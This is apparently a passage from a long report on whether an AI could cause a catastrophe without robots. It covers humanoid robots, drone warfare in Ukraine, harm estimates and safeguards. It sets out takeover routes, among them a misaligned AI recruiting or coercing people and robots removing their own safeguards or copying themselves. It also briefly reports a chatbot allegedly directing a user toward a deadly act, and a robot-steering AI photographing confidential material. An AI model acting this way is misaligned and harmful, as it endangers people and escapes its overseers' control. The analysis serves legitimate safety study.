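The argument's main weakness is that it assumes free labour. Input-output tables describe an economy in which people do all the awkward jobs, and the calculation removes their wages without evidence that robots can do their work. The estimates of a one-year doubling time therefore don't support Cotra's date over Lee's. If they are right, though, a robot economy could catch up with the human one very soon after becoming self-sufficient. If it began at a thousandth of the size, it would need ten doublings, which would take about ten years at one doubling a year.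 At one doubling a week it would take ten weeks, if it could get the materials.

### How robots learn from demonstrations

Cotra is hopeful about robot brains largely because of robot foundation models, which are large trained models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Until a few years ago, engineers usually had to develop a separate program for each skill, such as climbing stairs or stitching a wound. They now often build a general model in this way:

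1. They start with a model that has already learned from the web to answer questions about pictures.
2. They take the entries that it uses least in its vocabulary and give each a new meaning as a small movement. The model can then produce movements in the same way that it produces words.
3. People steer a robot by remote control through many tasks, while a computer records the instruction, the camera images and the movements.
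4. The engineers train the model on these recordings until it produces much the same movements from the same images and instruction.

Some newer models have a separate part that produces the robot's movements. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of the research organisation Convergent Robotics, give the example of π0.5, which can work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. They attribute this to its varied training data, 97.6% of which came from sources such as other kinds of robot, web images and hand-labelled task steps. But they also report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at new kinds of task and do worse with unfamiliar objects and instructions.

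Data for training robots is severely limited. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), a large language model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes, each a recording of one attempt at a task. Developers can produce more data in simulation, but simulations often miss real-world complications.

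In published tests, robots typically succeed about 80 to 90% of the time, in controlled conditions and on tasks the researchers have chosen. Success rates are probably lower in ordinary homes. The chance of finishing a job also falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If a robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a twenty-step job only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 82% of the time. This exaggerates the problem for some work, since a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again, but a robot in a power station would have fewer chances to correct a mistake.

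### How many humanoids there are

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In 2025, Chinese makers shipped 14,400 humanoid robots, about 80% of the world total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a world total of about 18,000. Shipments therefore seem on course to roughly triple in a year, though the two years' figures may not count the same things.

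Most of these robots do not do the work that an AI would need. Vedomosti names shops, theme parks and public transport as the main source of growth. AgiBot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese chain of parks by the end of the year. Unitree sells mainly to schools and researchers. Some robots in pharmacies have moved from trials to everyday work, but the use of robots in factories and warehouses is still mostly experimental. Counterpoint expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027.

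Price is another obstacle. The average selling price of a humanoid was as high as $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford review, though some small models now cost far less. The review describes some humanoids as ready for simple assembly and inspection, but not for work among the general public.

If an AI took over every humanoid shipped so far in 2026, it would have fewer workers than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which employs more than 80,000 people. It would also have millions of industrial robots, but most of them are fixed in place and rely on people to bring them parts and repair them. The growth in humanoid shipments is more favourable to Cotra than the current total. If companies ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and annual shipments double every year, they will have made 100 million, the lower of Lee's figures, by the end of 2036. If shipments triple every year, they will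 reach that figure in 2033. New industries seldom grow that fast for so long, and the calculation ignores robots that wear out.

### Brooks on dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba and has built humanoids since the 1990s, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies are training robots on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, two American makers of humanoids, had said their robots would learn manual skills by watching videos of people. Brooks argues that video leaves out touch, which human dexterity depends on.

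The companies hope to repeat the success of machine learning with speech, images and language. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form that kept the important information. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from decades of work on compressing voices for the telephone while keeping them intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, send and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 in each fingertip, and the muscles also sense force.

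Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. Brooks takes this as evidence that robots will need a far better sense of touch than anyone has built. The experiment does show that touch matters, but the woman still lit the match. A robot that took half a minute over each match might be too slow for a company but good enough for an AI that had nobody else to do the work. However, the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice, so a robot without a sense of touch might do worse than she did.

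Brooks also thinks companies may be teaching robots the wrong thing. Most methods train a robot to respond directly to what it senses at each moment, while people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Scientific American reports, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem." Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

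Even if Brooks is right about human hands, robots may not need to copy them. Self-driving cars lack anything like a human eye but compensate by adding laser and radar sensors, and robots might similarly combine several kinds of crude touch sensor. Lee suggests that people could also redesign machines with bigger knobs. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like people or today's models.

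### The case for physical AI safety

If robots do become dexterous, an AI will depend less on persuading people. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking make this argument for the Physical AI Safety Institute, which they founded to encourage research on the subject. They point out that a language model would need to get people to do the important steps of setting off a bomb, while a capable robot could gather the parts, assemble the weapon and put it in place. In Vermeer's terms, capable robots would give an AI much of the ability to carry on without people, and would reduce its need for human helpers before then.

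One of Häon and Stocking's examples is a lawsuit against Google, which alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot sent a user to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate any witnesses. The man waited, but the truck did not come and he went home. They think a robot in his place would have removed the human bottleneck. If the allegation is true, though, the chatbot did persuade the man to go, and the truck would not have come for a robot either. The volunteer who refused to approve an agent's malicious code during AISI's tests is a better example of a person getting in an AI's way.

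Häon and Stocking accept that today's AI systems could more easily get people to do something than control a robot well enough to do it. They worry that safety research will be late if it waits for this to change. They doubt that safety training for chatbots will carry over to robots, and cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material at a user's request.

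Alt and colleagues agree with them and add that robots could be harder to shut down than software. People might have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes one by one to switch them off, and a permanent connection for doing this remotely would also give hijackers a way in. A robot with access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards, and in the extreme case robots could build copies of themselves. No robot can do this yet without a great deal of human help, so the possibility is a reason for research rather than evidence of a present danger.

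### What would change their minds

Lee and Cotra agree on much of what to watch. In their conversation, Lee says he would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoids improved faster than he expects, especially in cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would count against his view even if they were not very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that specialised machines were doing most of each job and people the rest. The 2026 shipments are therefore some evidence against his view, but robots that greet theme park visitors are not evidence that anyone has solved the repair problem.

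Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if automation of any kind stopped taking on more of the work of making chips and electricity. She would also like to see a graph of how robot hands are improving, and to know whether $100 million could build a great one. Evidence about hands would not change her mind completely, because she thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoids. Brooks has given a clearer test of his view. He would be wrong if a company made a profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity before the autumn of 2035.

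If much more capable agents kept failing to recruit people or gain control of dangerous equipment, that would be evidence against the view that an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots. There would be less reason to rely on human helpers to refuse if an agent kept a group working for months on something harmful without the group realising it was harmful.

Cotra wants researchers to go through the production of chips and electricity step by step and count how many people today's AI systems depend on. Nobody has yet worked out this number, which may be the most useful one to know. She guesses it is tens of millions, and Lee agrees. If it fell to a few thousand, or a few hundred, an AI would no longer need a robot for every job, because it could coerce that many people or find that many willing to help.

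## What intelligence adds to a machine's power to do harm

A hostile AI without robots would have to find a way to act on the physical world. Robots could use force without a hostile AI, but they could not change their methods when people resisted. People who think intelligence is the danger expect such robots to fail at that point, while those who fear armed or self-copying machines think the robots' inability to adapt might not save anyone.

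### Randall Munroe's robot apocalypse

A 2012 thought experiment supports the second group. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe supposes that every existing machine suddenly attacks people, blindly and without any new technology. The machines have a hostile aim and a simultaneous start, which would be very hard to arrange in reality, and lack only the ability to adapt. Munroe, who once worked on robots at NASA, expects the revolt to end quickly because the robots would break down or get stuck against walls.

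He starts with laboratory robots, most of which would charge at a closed door and fall over. Hours later, the few that got out would be in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers they had mistaken for humans. This was only a mild exaggeration at the time. Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse* describes a 2015 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which all but three teams failed to get their robot out of a stationary car. Humanoids have since learned to run and dance, and some robots can open doors, though most still struggle in unfamiliar places.

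Factory arms, the biggest robots in the scenario, are fixed to the floor. They could kill anyone within reach, but everyone else would leave the building, and this has hardly changed.

*Parked cars* in the scenario would have no way to find people. They could only accelerate blindly, and there are far more trees and telephone poles to hit than pedestrians. This part of the scenario has dated more, because a few thousand robotaxis now drive with nobody at the wheel and many new cars have cameras that detect pedestrians so that the car can brake for them. A hostile program could use the same cameras to steer toward people.

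*Moving cars* would be more dangerous, mainly to the people inside. Munroe estimates how many there are on American roads by dividing the distance Americans drive in a year by the average speed of a moving car. With the hours in a year written out, the sum is

$$\frac{3\ \text{trillion miles a year}}{8{,}760\ \text{hours a year} \times 30\ \text{miles an hour}} \approx 11.4\ \text{million cars}$$

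He rounds this to ten million. The speed is the weakest input, because it comes from a website for diesel truck owners. At 25 miles an hour the answer would be 13.7 million cars, and at 40 it would be 8.6 million. The estimate is also an average over day and night, so an attack at rush hour would find many more cars on the road. Americans' annual driving distance is now roughly a tenth higher, which would raise the unrounded estimate to about 12.6 million.

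Munroe expects many deaths, but not enough to be decisive. To kill a million people in the United States, about one moving car in eleven would have to kill somebody. In 2012, drivers could resist by steering, because the steering wheel was mechanically linked to the wheels, or by pulling the parking brake. Both defences are weaker now because many cars have electronic parking brakes and a few models have no mechanical steering link. If every moving car in the world accelerated at once, the deaths might reach the threshold for a catastrophe even if the cars had no intelligence. But somebody would first have to break into the systems of dozens of manufacturers, and older cars would not respond.

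Munroe thought military drones were the closest thing to the robots in the *Terminator* films, but he expected them to run out of fuel and missiles soon, and many to be stuck in their hangars. He was thinking of a small number of large, expensive aircraft. The biggest change since he wrote is that armies now buy small attack drones by the million.

Nuclear weapons are the exception to his reassuring conclusion. People have to turn the launch keys, but in his scenario all the computers that inform those people give false information. Some officers would ignore a false order and others would not. This deception takes more skill than anything else in the scenario. Officers exposed past false alarms by checking another source, so someone would have to write one false account for all the computers to give.

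Munroe also points out that nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics. Since people and computers tend to be in the same places, machines trying to take over from humanity would be bombing themselves. The pulse would not deter machines that attacked blindly, because they would have no plans for afterwards.

### Machines, harm per hour and hours

Earlier, this report used Norbert Wiener's argument about fast machines to derive a rough formula in which harm equals the number of machines in action, times the harm each does per hour, times the hours until people stop them. The formula is this report's own aid to comparison, not an established model, and it also helps show where intelligence matters.

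The harm per hour depends on how often a machine attacks, how likely each attack is to reach someone, and how many people a successful attack hurts. A machine that can find and recognise people will waste fewer attacks. If it can also get round a barricade or a jammed signal, people will need longer to stop it. An intelligent machine might also increase the number of machines, for instance by finding more to hijack, but intelligence mainly affects the harm per hour and the time it takes to stop them.

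The numbers in this table are assumptions.

| Case | Machines | Deaths per machine per hour | Hours until stopped | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that cannot adapt | 10,000 | 0.01 | 72 | 7,200 |
| The same robots, adapting well enough to last fourteen months | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Weak machines that have copied themselves | 10 million | 0.001 | 100 | 1 million |
| Nuclear warheads launched at cities | 10 | 100,000 | 1 | 1 million |

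The product treats the harm per hour as constant, but people usually learn how to avoid a machine before they manage to stop it. Suppose the harm per hour starts at *r₀* for each of *N* machines and halves every *h* hours. Even if the machines run for ever, the total is only

$$H = \frac{N r_0 h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\, N r_0 h$$

If the harm per hour from the robots in the first row halves every three days, total deaths approach a limit of about 10,400. An off switch would save fairly few lives, because people would have learned to avoid the robots anyway. If the robots adapted as fast as people did, the harm per hour would not fall and total deaths would have no such limit.

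Machines without intelligence could still cause a catastrophe if a single act did enormous harm, as in a mistaken nuclear launch, or if there were enough of them, as with self-copying machines. In most other cases, people have to supply the judgement, either by steering the machines or by redesigning them when they stop working.

### What remote control achieves in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a good test of the scheme because both sides use enormous numbers of cheap drones and have varied how much of the work a person does. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) estimates that drones caused under 10% of casualties, including the wounded, in 2022 and 70 to 80% by 2025. Over much of that time, drone production grew from tens of thousands a year to millions. The New York Times similarly attributed 70% of casualties to drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s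 Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

People did nearly all of this by remote control. Typically, a pilot wearing video goggles steers a small first-person-view (FPV) drone into a target. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance. Drones became the war's main cause of casualties while people still did almost all of the seeing and deciding.

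DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine officially counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, or about 94 an hour. Nearly a third hit people. Even if each of those had killed one person, which is certainly an overestimate, a million deaths would have taken more than three and a half years. The count covers only one side and comes from a government at war, so it is not neutral evidence, but it suggests how much industry and labour a catastrophe caused by piloted drones would require.

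The force Ukraine used near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 looked even more like a robot army, but people were steering the machines from a distance, as *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. Ukraine attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those that weren't destroyed drove back to the Ukrainian lines.

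A human operator's judgement does not protect civilians if the operator wants to kill them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, has collected reports of Russian strikes on civilian targets with first-person-view (FPV) drones between August and December 2025. It offers them as examples rather than a full count. The operator of an FPV drone can see the target on a live video feed, so many of these strikes were probably deliberate.

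### What jamming does to it

A piloted drone usually crashes if jamming breaks its link to the pilot. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. He put the overall success rate of its missions at 20 to 30%, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*. Jamming caused some of the failures, but parts also broke, trees blocked the signal, and the drones could seldom fly in rain or darkness. This is a first-hand account from someone who was not selling drones, though it covers only one team in one sector.

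The most successful early countermeasure to the jamming did not involve AI. Some drones now trail a thin optical cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Kostiuk and colleagues say the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), a weaker source, reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian drones use a cable.

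Russia's guided bombs are a similar case. They became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, an improvement researchers attribute to better satellite navigation equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). Engineers adapted the bombs to the jamming; the bombs did not adapt on their own.

An enemy can stop a piloted machine by jamming it or by attacking its pilot. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports rapidly rising casualties among Ukrainian drone operators in 2025. Russian units were still hunting them a year later, according to Forces News. This weakness would matter much less to an AI commanding a robot army than to a human commander.

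### What onboard tracking changes

Usually, a pilot flies the drone towards a target and selects it. Software then recognises the target in the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the signal fails. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot who said his team "simply could not hit" one distant target without the software.

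The most widely repeated figures come from CSIS, which says autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from about 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a drone that succeeds one time in nine needs nine attempts per success on average. But both come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who want to sell the software. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which is right only if piloted drones already succeeded about 20% of the time. Starting from 10%, it would be seven or eight times.

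In early 2025, developers claimed hit rates of around 80% for their AI drones, but frontline commanders reported mixed results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* noted that at one stage the drones could not hit moving trucks.

By September 2026, drones could hit a moving target without a pilot steering them, at least on a test range. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of drones from seven companies. Each company had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle twice while the pilot's hands were off the controls, and six succeeded.

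The ministry published a pass mark rather than a hit rate, but the result gives a rough idea of the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a company passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With a *p* of about 76%, six of the seven companies would pass on average. If *p* were 50%, six or more would pass about one time in sixteen, and with Jajcay's 20 to 30%, less than one time in a thousand. The test therefore supports the claim that the software can be accurate, but it covered only seven companies, and nobody was shooting at the drones or trying to hide from them. In another official trial in 2026, drones from eight makers flew under jamming, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said only that "certain solutions" completed the full cycle.

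The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026. It does not give the starting number, so the increase could be from a few hundred strikes or from tens of thousands.

In the scheme's terms, onboard tracking mainly raises the chance that each attack succeeds, perhaps by a factor of three to eight. It also removes one way of stopping the machine. An army could match the first effect without AI by sending several times as many drones, if it could find the drones and pilots. Tracking software therefore increases an existing danger. It could matter more to a small group, because people can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

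### Who does the adapting

A drone that follows a moving vehicle adapts, but only within a single flight and to one kind of change. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes such AI as a computing system that compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the steering. It does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. Another expert in the same article doubts that operators will disappear even in the medium term, partly because a drone that erred on a long flight could endanger its own side or civilians.

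The other kind of adaptation happens between flights, when people study the other side's new defences and change the machine in response. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks. CSIS says target recognition models also need continual updates with new battlefield data, because opponents keep improving their methods of evasion.

The FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, suggests what happens when a weapon falls behind the defences against it. It apparently took Russian air defences by surprise when it appeared in late 2024. Its effectiveness then went through a "long and steep decline", according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*, though it may have begun to recover by mid-2026. The decline resembles the falling harm per hour in the formula, and happened even though engineers were trying to improve the drone.

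Air defences also stop many drones. Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach well-defended Russian targets, according to officers' estimates in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukraine's General Staff says its forces shoot down nearly 60% of Russia's jet-powered drones on average, as UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports. Both figures come from people fighting the war, and the second is Ukraine's account of its own success. They also depend on defences that most cities lack, so a much larger share of drones could get through at first in a surprise attack elsewhere.

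If every drone in Ukraine turned on both armies tomorrow, the short-range ones would be deadly for as long as their batteries lasted. Nobody would recharge them, build replacements or update their software, and the engineers who now adapt them would be trying to stop them. To keep going, the drones would need an AI that could do the engineers' work, which is much harder than tracking a vehicle. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that people would be wholly or partly out of the process by 2027. In the autumn of 2026, the defence ministry still said that a human decides on every strike.

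### Humanoids that seem to fight back

Videos of robots hitting people make it look as if machines are already resisting humans. In September 2026, a security camera video from a shop in Saratov, Russia, spread widely online. In it, a man lightly shoves a humanoid robot, apparently a Unitree G1. The robot recoils, plays fight music and throws high kicks while two shop assistants try to hold it, and one kick seems to hit an assistant in the groin. After about twenty seconds, it raises its arms and stops. The Russian broadcaster RT wrote that the robot had glitched and attacked a customer, and one viewer predicted that robots would soon be tearing off people's arms in public.

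*Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved* (Tangermann, 2026) lists less dramatic explanations. Someone might have been controlling the robot remotely, it might have been running a fixed demonstration routine, or the shop might have staged the incident to get views. Nobody has confirmed the cause. The music makes a fixed routine plausible, since a robot would not need music to defend itself. The robot also seems to have kept kicking regardless of who was in front of it.

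Earlier cases had similar causes where anyone established them:

- *A fault at a public event.* In February 2025 a Unitree humanoid lurched towards the crowd at a festival in China, and security guards pulled it back. The organisers put it down to a robot failure.
- *A control program in the wrong situation.* In July 2025 a humanoid hanging from a frame in an American workshop thrashed about violently. Its owner said they had started a whole-body control program while its feet were off the ground. The program was presumably trying to regain its balance and failing, so it kept making larger movements.
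- *Remote operation.* In December 2025 a humanoid kicked a man in the groin while copying his movements from a motion-capture suit. The kick was his own, repeated a moment later.

These videos are persuasive partly because the robots look like people. A shove followed by a kick looks like revenge, whereas a factory arm that hit someone would look like an accident. Scientific American describes the related mistake of assuming that a machine that can do something difficult can also do everything easier. A robot's high kick may be a recorded motion that it plays whether or not anyone is there, so the kick doesn't show that the robot can fight.

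None of these incidents comes close to an uprising. Each involved one machine, and none is known to have changed its behaviour to overcome the people who stopped it. The danger is the ordinary one of being near a strong, faulty machine, and it will grow as companies put more humanoids in shops.

### The pathways compared

The table at the end of this section applies the replacement test to the main routes to catastrophe. *Reach* is how many people the machines could get to. *Adaptation* is whether they can change their methods, and *persistence* is how long they could continue against resistance. *Coordination* is how they act together, and *replication* is how their numbers grow. The table omits mines and factory robots because neither has come near the threshold of a catastrophe.

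A route counts as "AI-independent" only if it can reach its full scale without AI, so routes that AI amplifies are listed only as "AI-amplified." An attack by a misaligned AI counts as "AI-dependent" even if human attackers could use the same weapons, because replacing the AI with people or fixed rules would remove the attacker.

Three of the classifications are uncertain. Hijacked vehicles and computer worms may not be able to cause a catastrophe at all, and free-living replicators might turn out to depend on AI.

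| Pathway | Reach | Adaptation | Persistence | Coordination | Replication | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nuclear launch on a false alarm | Whole countries within an hour | None needed | None needed | Fixed rules | None | AI-independent |
| One hostile command to most of the world's connected vehicles | People in or near moving vehicles | None after the command | Minutes to hours | A shared start only | None | AI-amplified |
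| Mass killing by a state with piloted drones or robots | Wherever pilots can send them | People supply it | As long as the state can supply pilots and machines | People supply it | None; factories build more | AI-amplified |
| A worm that attacks dangerous machinery | Every computer with the same flaw | None | Until owners close the flaw | Little | Seconds to minutes | AI-amplified |
| Free-living physical replicators | In principle the whole biosphere | Little needed | As long as materials and energy last | None needed | Very fast, if anyone can build them | AI-amplified |
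| A small group directing a large hijacked fleet for weeks | Wherever the robots already are | AI supplies it | Until owners regain control or cut the power | AI supplies it | None | AI-dependent |
| A misaligned AI acting through people and existing weapons | Potentially worldwide | High | Depends on human labour | AI supplies it | Copies of the software | AI-dependent |
| An uprising by self-sufficient AI with its own robots | Worldwide | High | Indefinite | AI supplies it | Robots build robots | AI-dependent |

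## Which safeguards fit which cause

A fence around a factory robot protects people when a sensor fails, and a treaty might restrain a general from ordering an attack, but neither safeguard helps with the other problem. People who disagree about what makes machines dangerous therefore disagree about what engineers should build and what governments should negotiate.

### Machines that follow fixed rules

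When a machine is strong but runs a simple program, engineers protect people by working out in advance what could go wrong. In 2025 ISO published a new edition of its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the installation around it, including fences and the tools the robot holds.

A fence usually has a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Where people and robots share a space, a scanner can stop the robot when a person comes too close. Leaving out the margin for measurement errors, the scanner has to detect the person at a distance of at least

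$$S = v_p\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s$$

Here *v_p* is the person's walking speed, which engineers usually take as 1.6 metres a second, and *v_r* is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes a time *t_r* to react and *t_s* to brake, and it travels a distance *d_s* while braking. If it moves at one metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, the required separation is 89 centimetres. Norbert Wiener's driver hits the wall because he reacts too late, whereas this calculation allows for the delay in advance. The calculation fails if the person is running or the scanner doesn't detect them.

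A robot can also work beside people if it is too weak or slow to injure them. The limits on force come partly from experiments in which volunteers said when pressure began to hurt. For a steady squeeze, the limits are about 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. They apply to blunt surfaces, so they give little protection from a robot holding a knife.

The safety equipment can fail too, so standards set reliability targets for it. A common target is "performance level d", which allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. If λ is the failure rate per hour, *N* robots that each run for *h* hours a year will have

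$$F = N \times h \times \lambda$$

failures a year on average. For 10,000 robots running 2,000 hours each, that is between two and 20. Most would hurt nobody, because someone also has to be in the way at that moment. But the target is for parts that fail at random, one robot at a time. It does not cover an attacker who switches off the same protection in all 10,000 robots at once.

An emergency stop either cuts the power immediately or brakes the machine first and then cuts the power. Both work well for an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect, and a drone that loses power in flight will fall. ISO has therefore been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A safe stop for such a robot might mean sitting down before the power goes off, but this requires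 its balance software to work when something has already gone wrong.

In the European Union, makers must meet safety requirements before selling a machine. A new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Under the new rules, makers must protect control systems against tampering. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

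In July 2026, the EU amended its plans so that machinery will no longer come under the AI Act's full set of rules for high-risk systems, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on preventing workplace accidents, says makers should in principle be spared a second conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation may be in force for a year and a half before it contains the detailed requirements for AI, although the AI Act's own rules for such products would not have started any sooner.

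### Hijacked robots

A *signed update* lets a robot check where its new software came from. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the software, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the software, the check fails and the robot rejects it. But the check shows only that the signer had the key, so it can't stop a thief who has stolen the key or a maker acting on its government's orders. It also can't stop attacks through other features, such as the Bluetooth feature for connecting a new robot to Wi-Fi, which researchers used to take over Unitree's robots in 2025.

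Owners can also keep robots on a network that does not connect to the internet or to office computers. This protection fails if somebody adds a connection for convenience. The Slammer worm, for example, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant through a contractor's link that bypassed the plant's firewall. Keeping robots isolated will also become harder if they rely on large AI models that run in distant data centres.

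The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of these duties into law for most products that contain software and connect to other devices. Since September 2026, makers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, makers must also ship products with secure settings, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The duty to fix flaws would have applied to the Unitree flaw, but the reporting duty probably would not have, because researchers found the flaw before any known attack. The Act leaves out cars, which have their own cybersecurity rules, and products made only for defence.

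Vermeer and colleagues at RAND arrange safeguards against hijacked robots in a pyramid. Safe physical design and reliable software form the base, protection against tampering and hacking comes next, and law is at the top, including liability, standards and bans. They suggest that robots accept updates only when at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station, so that nobody could reprogram a moving robot by radio. They also want every robot to have an encrypted wireless channel through which an authorised person could steer it away from danger. This channel would bring back some of the risk that the update rule is meant to remove, because a hijacker who broke into it could steer the robot.

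A hijacker can only do what the robot's body allows, so the same RAND team prefers specialised robots to general-purpose ones. A robot that doesn't need hands or a powerful onboard computer shouldn't have them. The team would allow robot vacuum cleaners in most homes and offices but keep them out of military command centres and the Oval Office. This is sensible advice, but specialisation doesn't guarantee safety, since a driverless lorry is very specialised and could kill a crowd.

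Vermeer and colleagues accept that restrictions like these would make robots much less useful, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Inspectors would struggle to check millions of robots, and a maker could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

### Weapons

When an army uses its weapons as intended, the main safeguards are legal and political, because emergency stops and signed updates offer no protection. The best example is the 1997 mine ban treaty, which prohibits any mine designed to explode when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it. The ban depends on what sets the mine off, so it applies whether the mine contains a pressure plate or a trained model. Member countries have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

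The treaty is weakest when its members feel threatened. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. A country can leave with six months' notice, unless it is at war when the notice runs out. Ukraine, which is at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow this.

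Autonomous weapons have no comparable treaty, though the general laws of war apply to them. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They agreed to keep working on an instrument on autonomous weapons for two more years but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

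About 100 countries backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block a decision. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest.

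Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention. Campaigners against mines did this after talks under the same convention in 1996 produced only restrictions. They got their treaty the following year, but the largest military powers did not join. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those powers might still make the weapons less acceptable and less common, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build them in large numbers.

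A treaty would also have to define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include those without AI, such as a cheap drone that attacks anything warm. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that autonomous weapons aimed at people could spread to armed groups and criminals. A treaty cannot bind criminal gangs, but it could leave fewer of these weapons for them to buy or steal.

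### Misaligned AI

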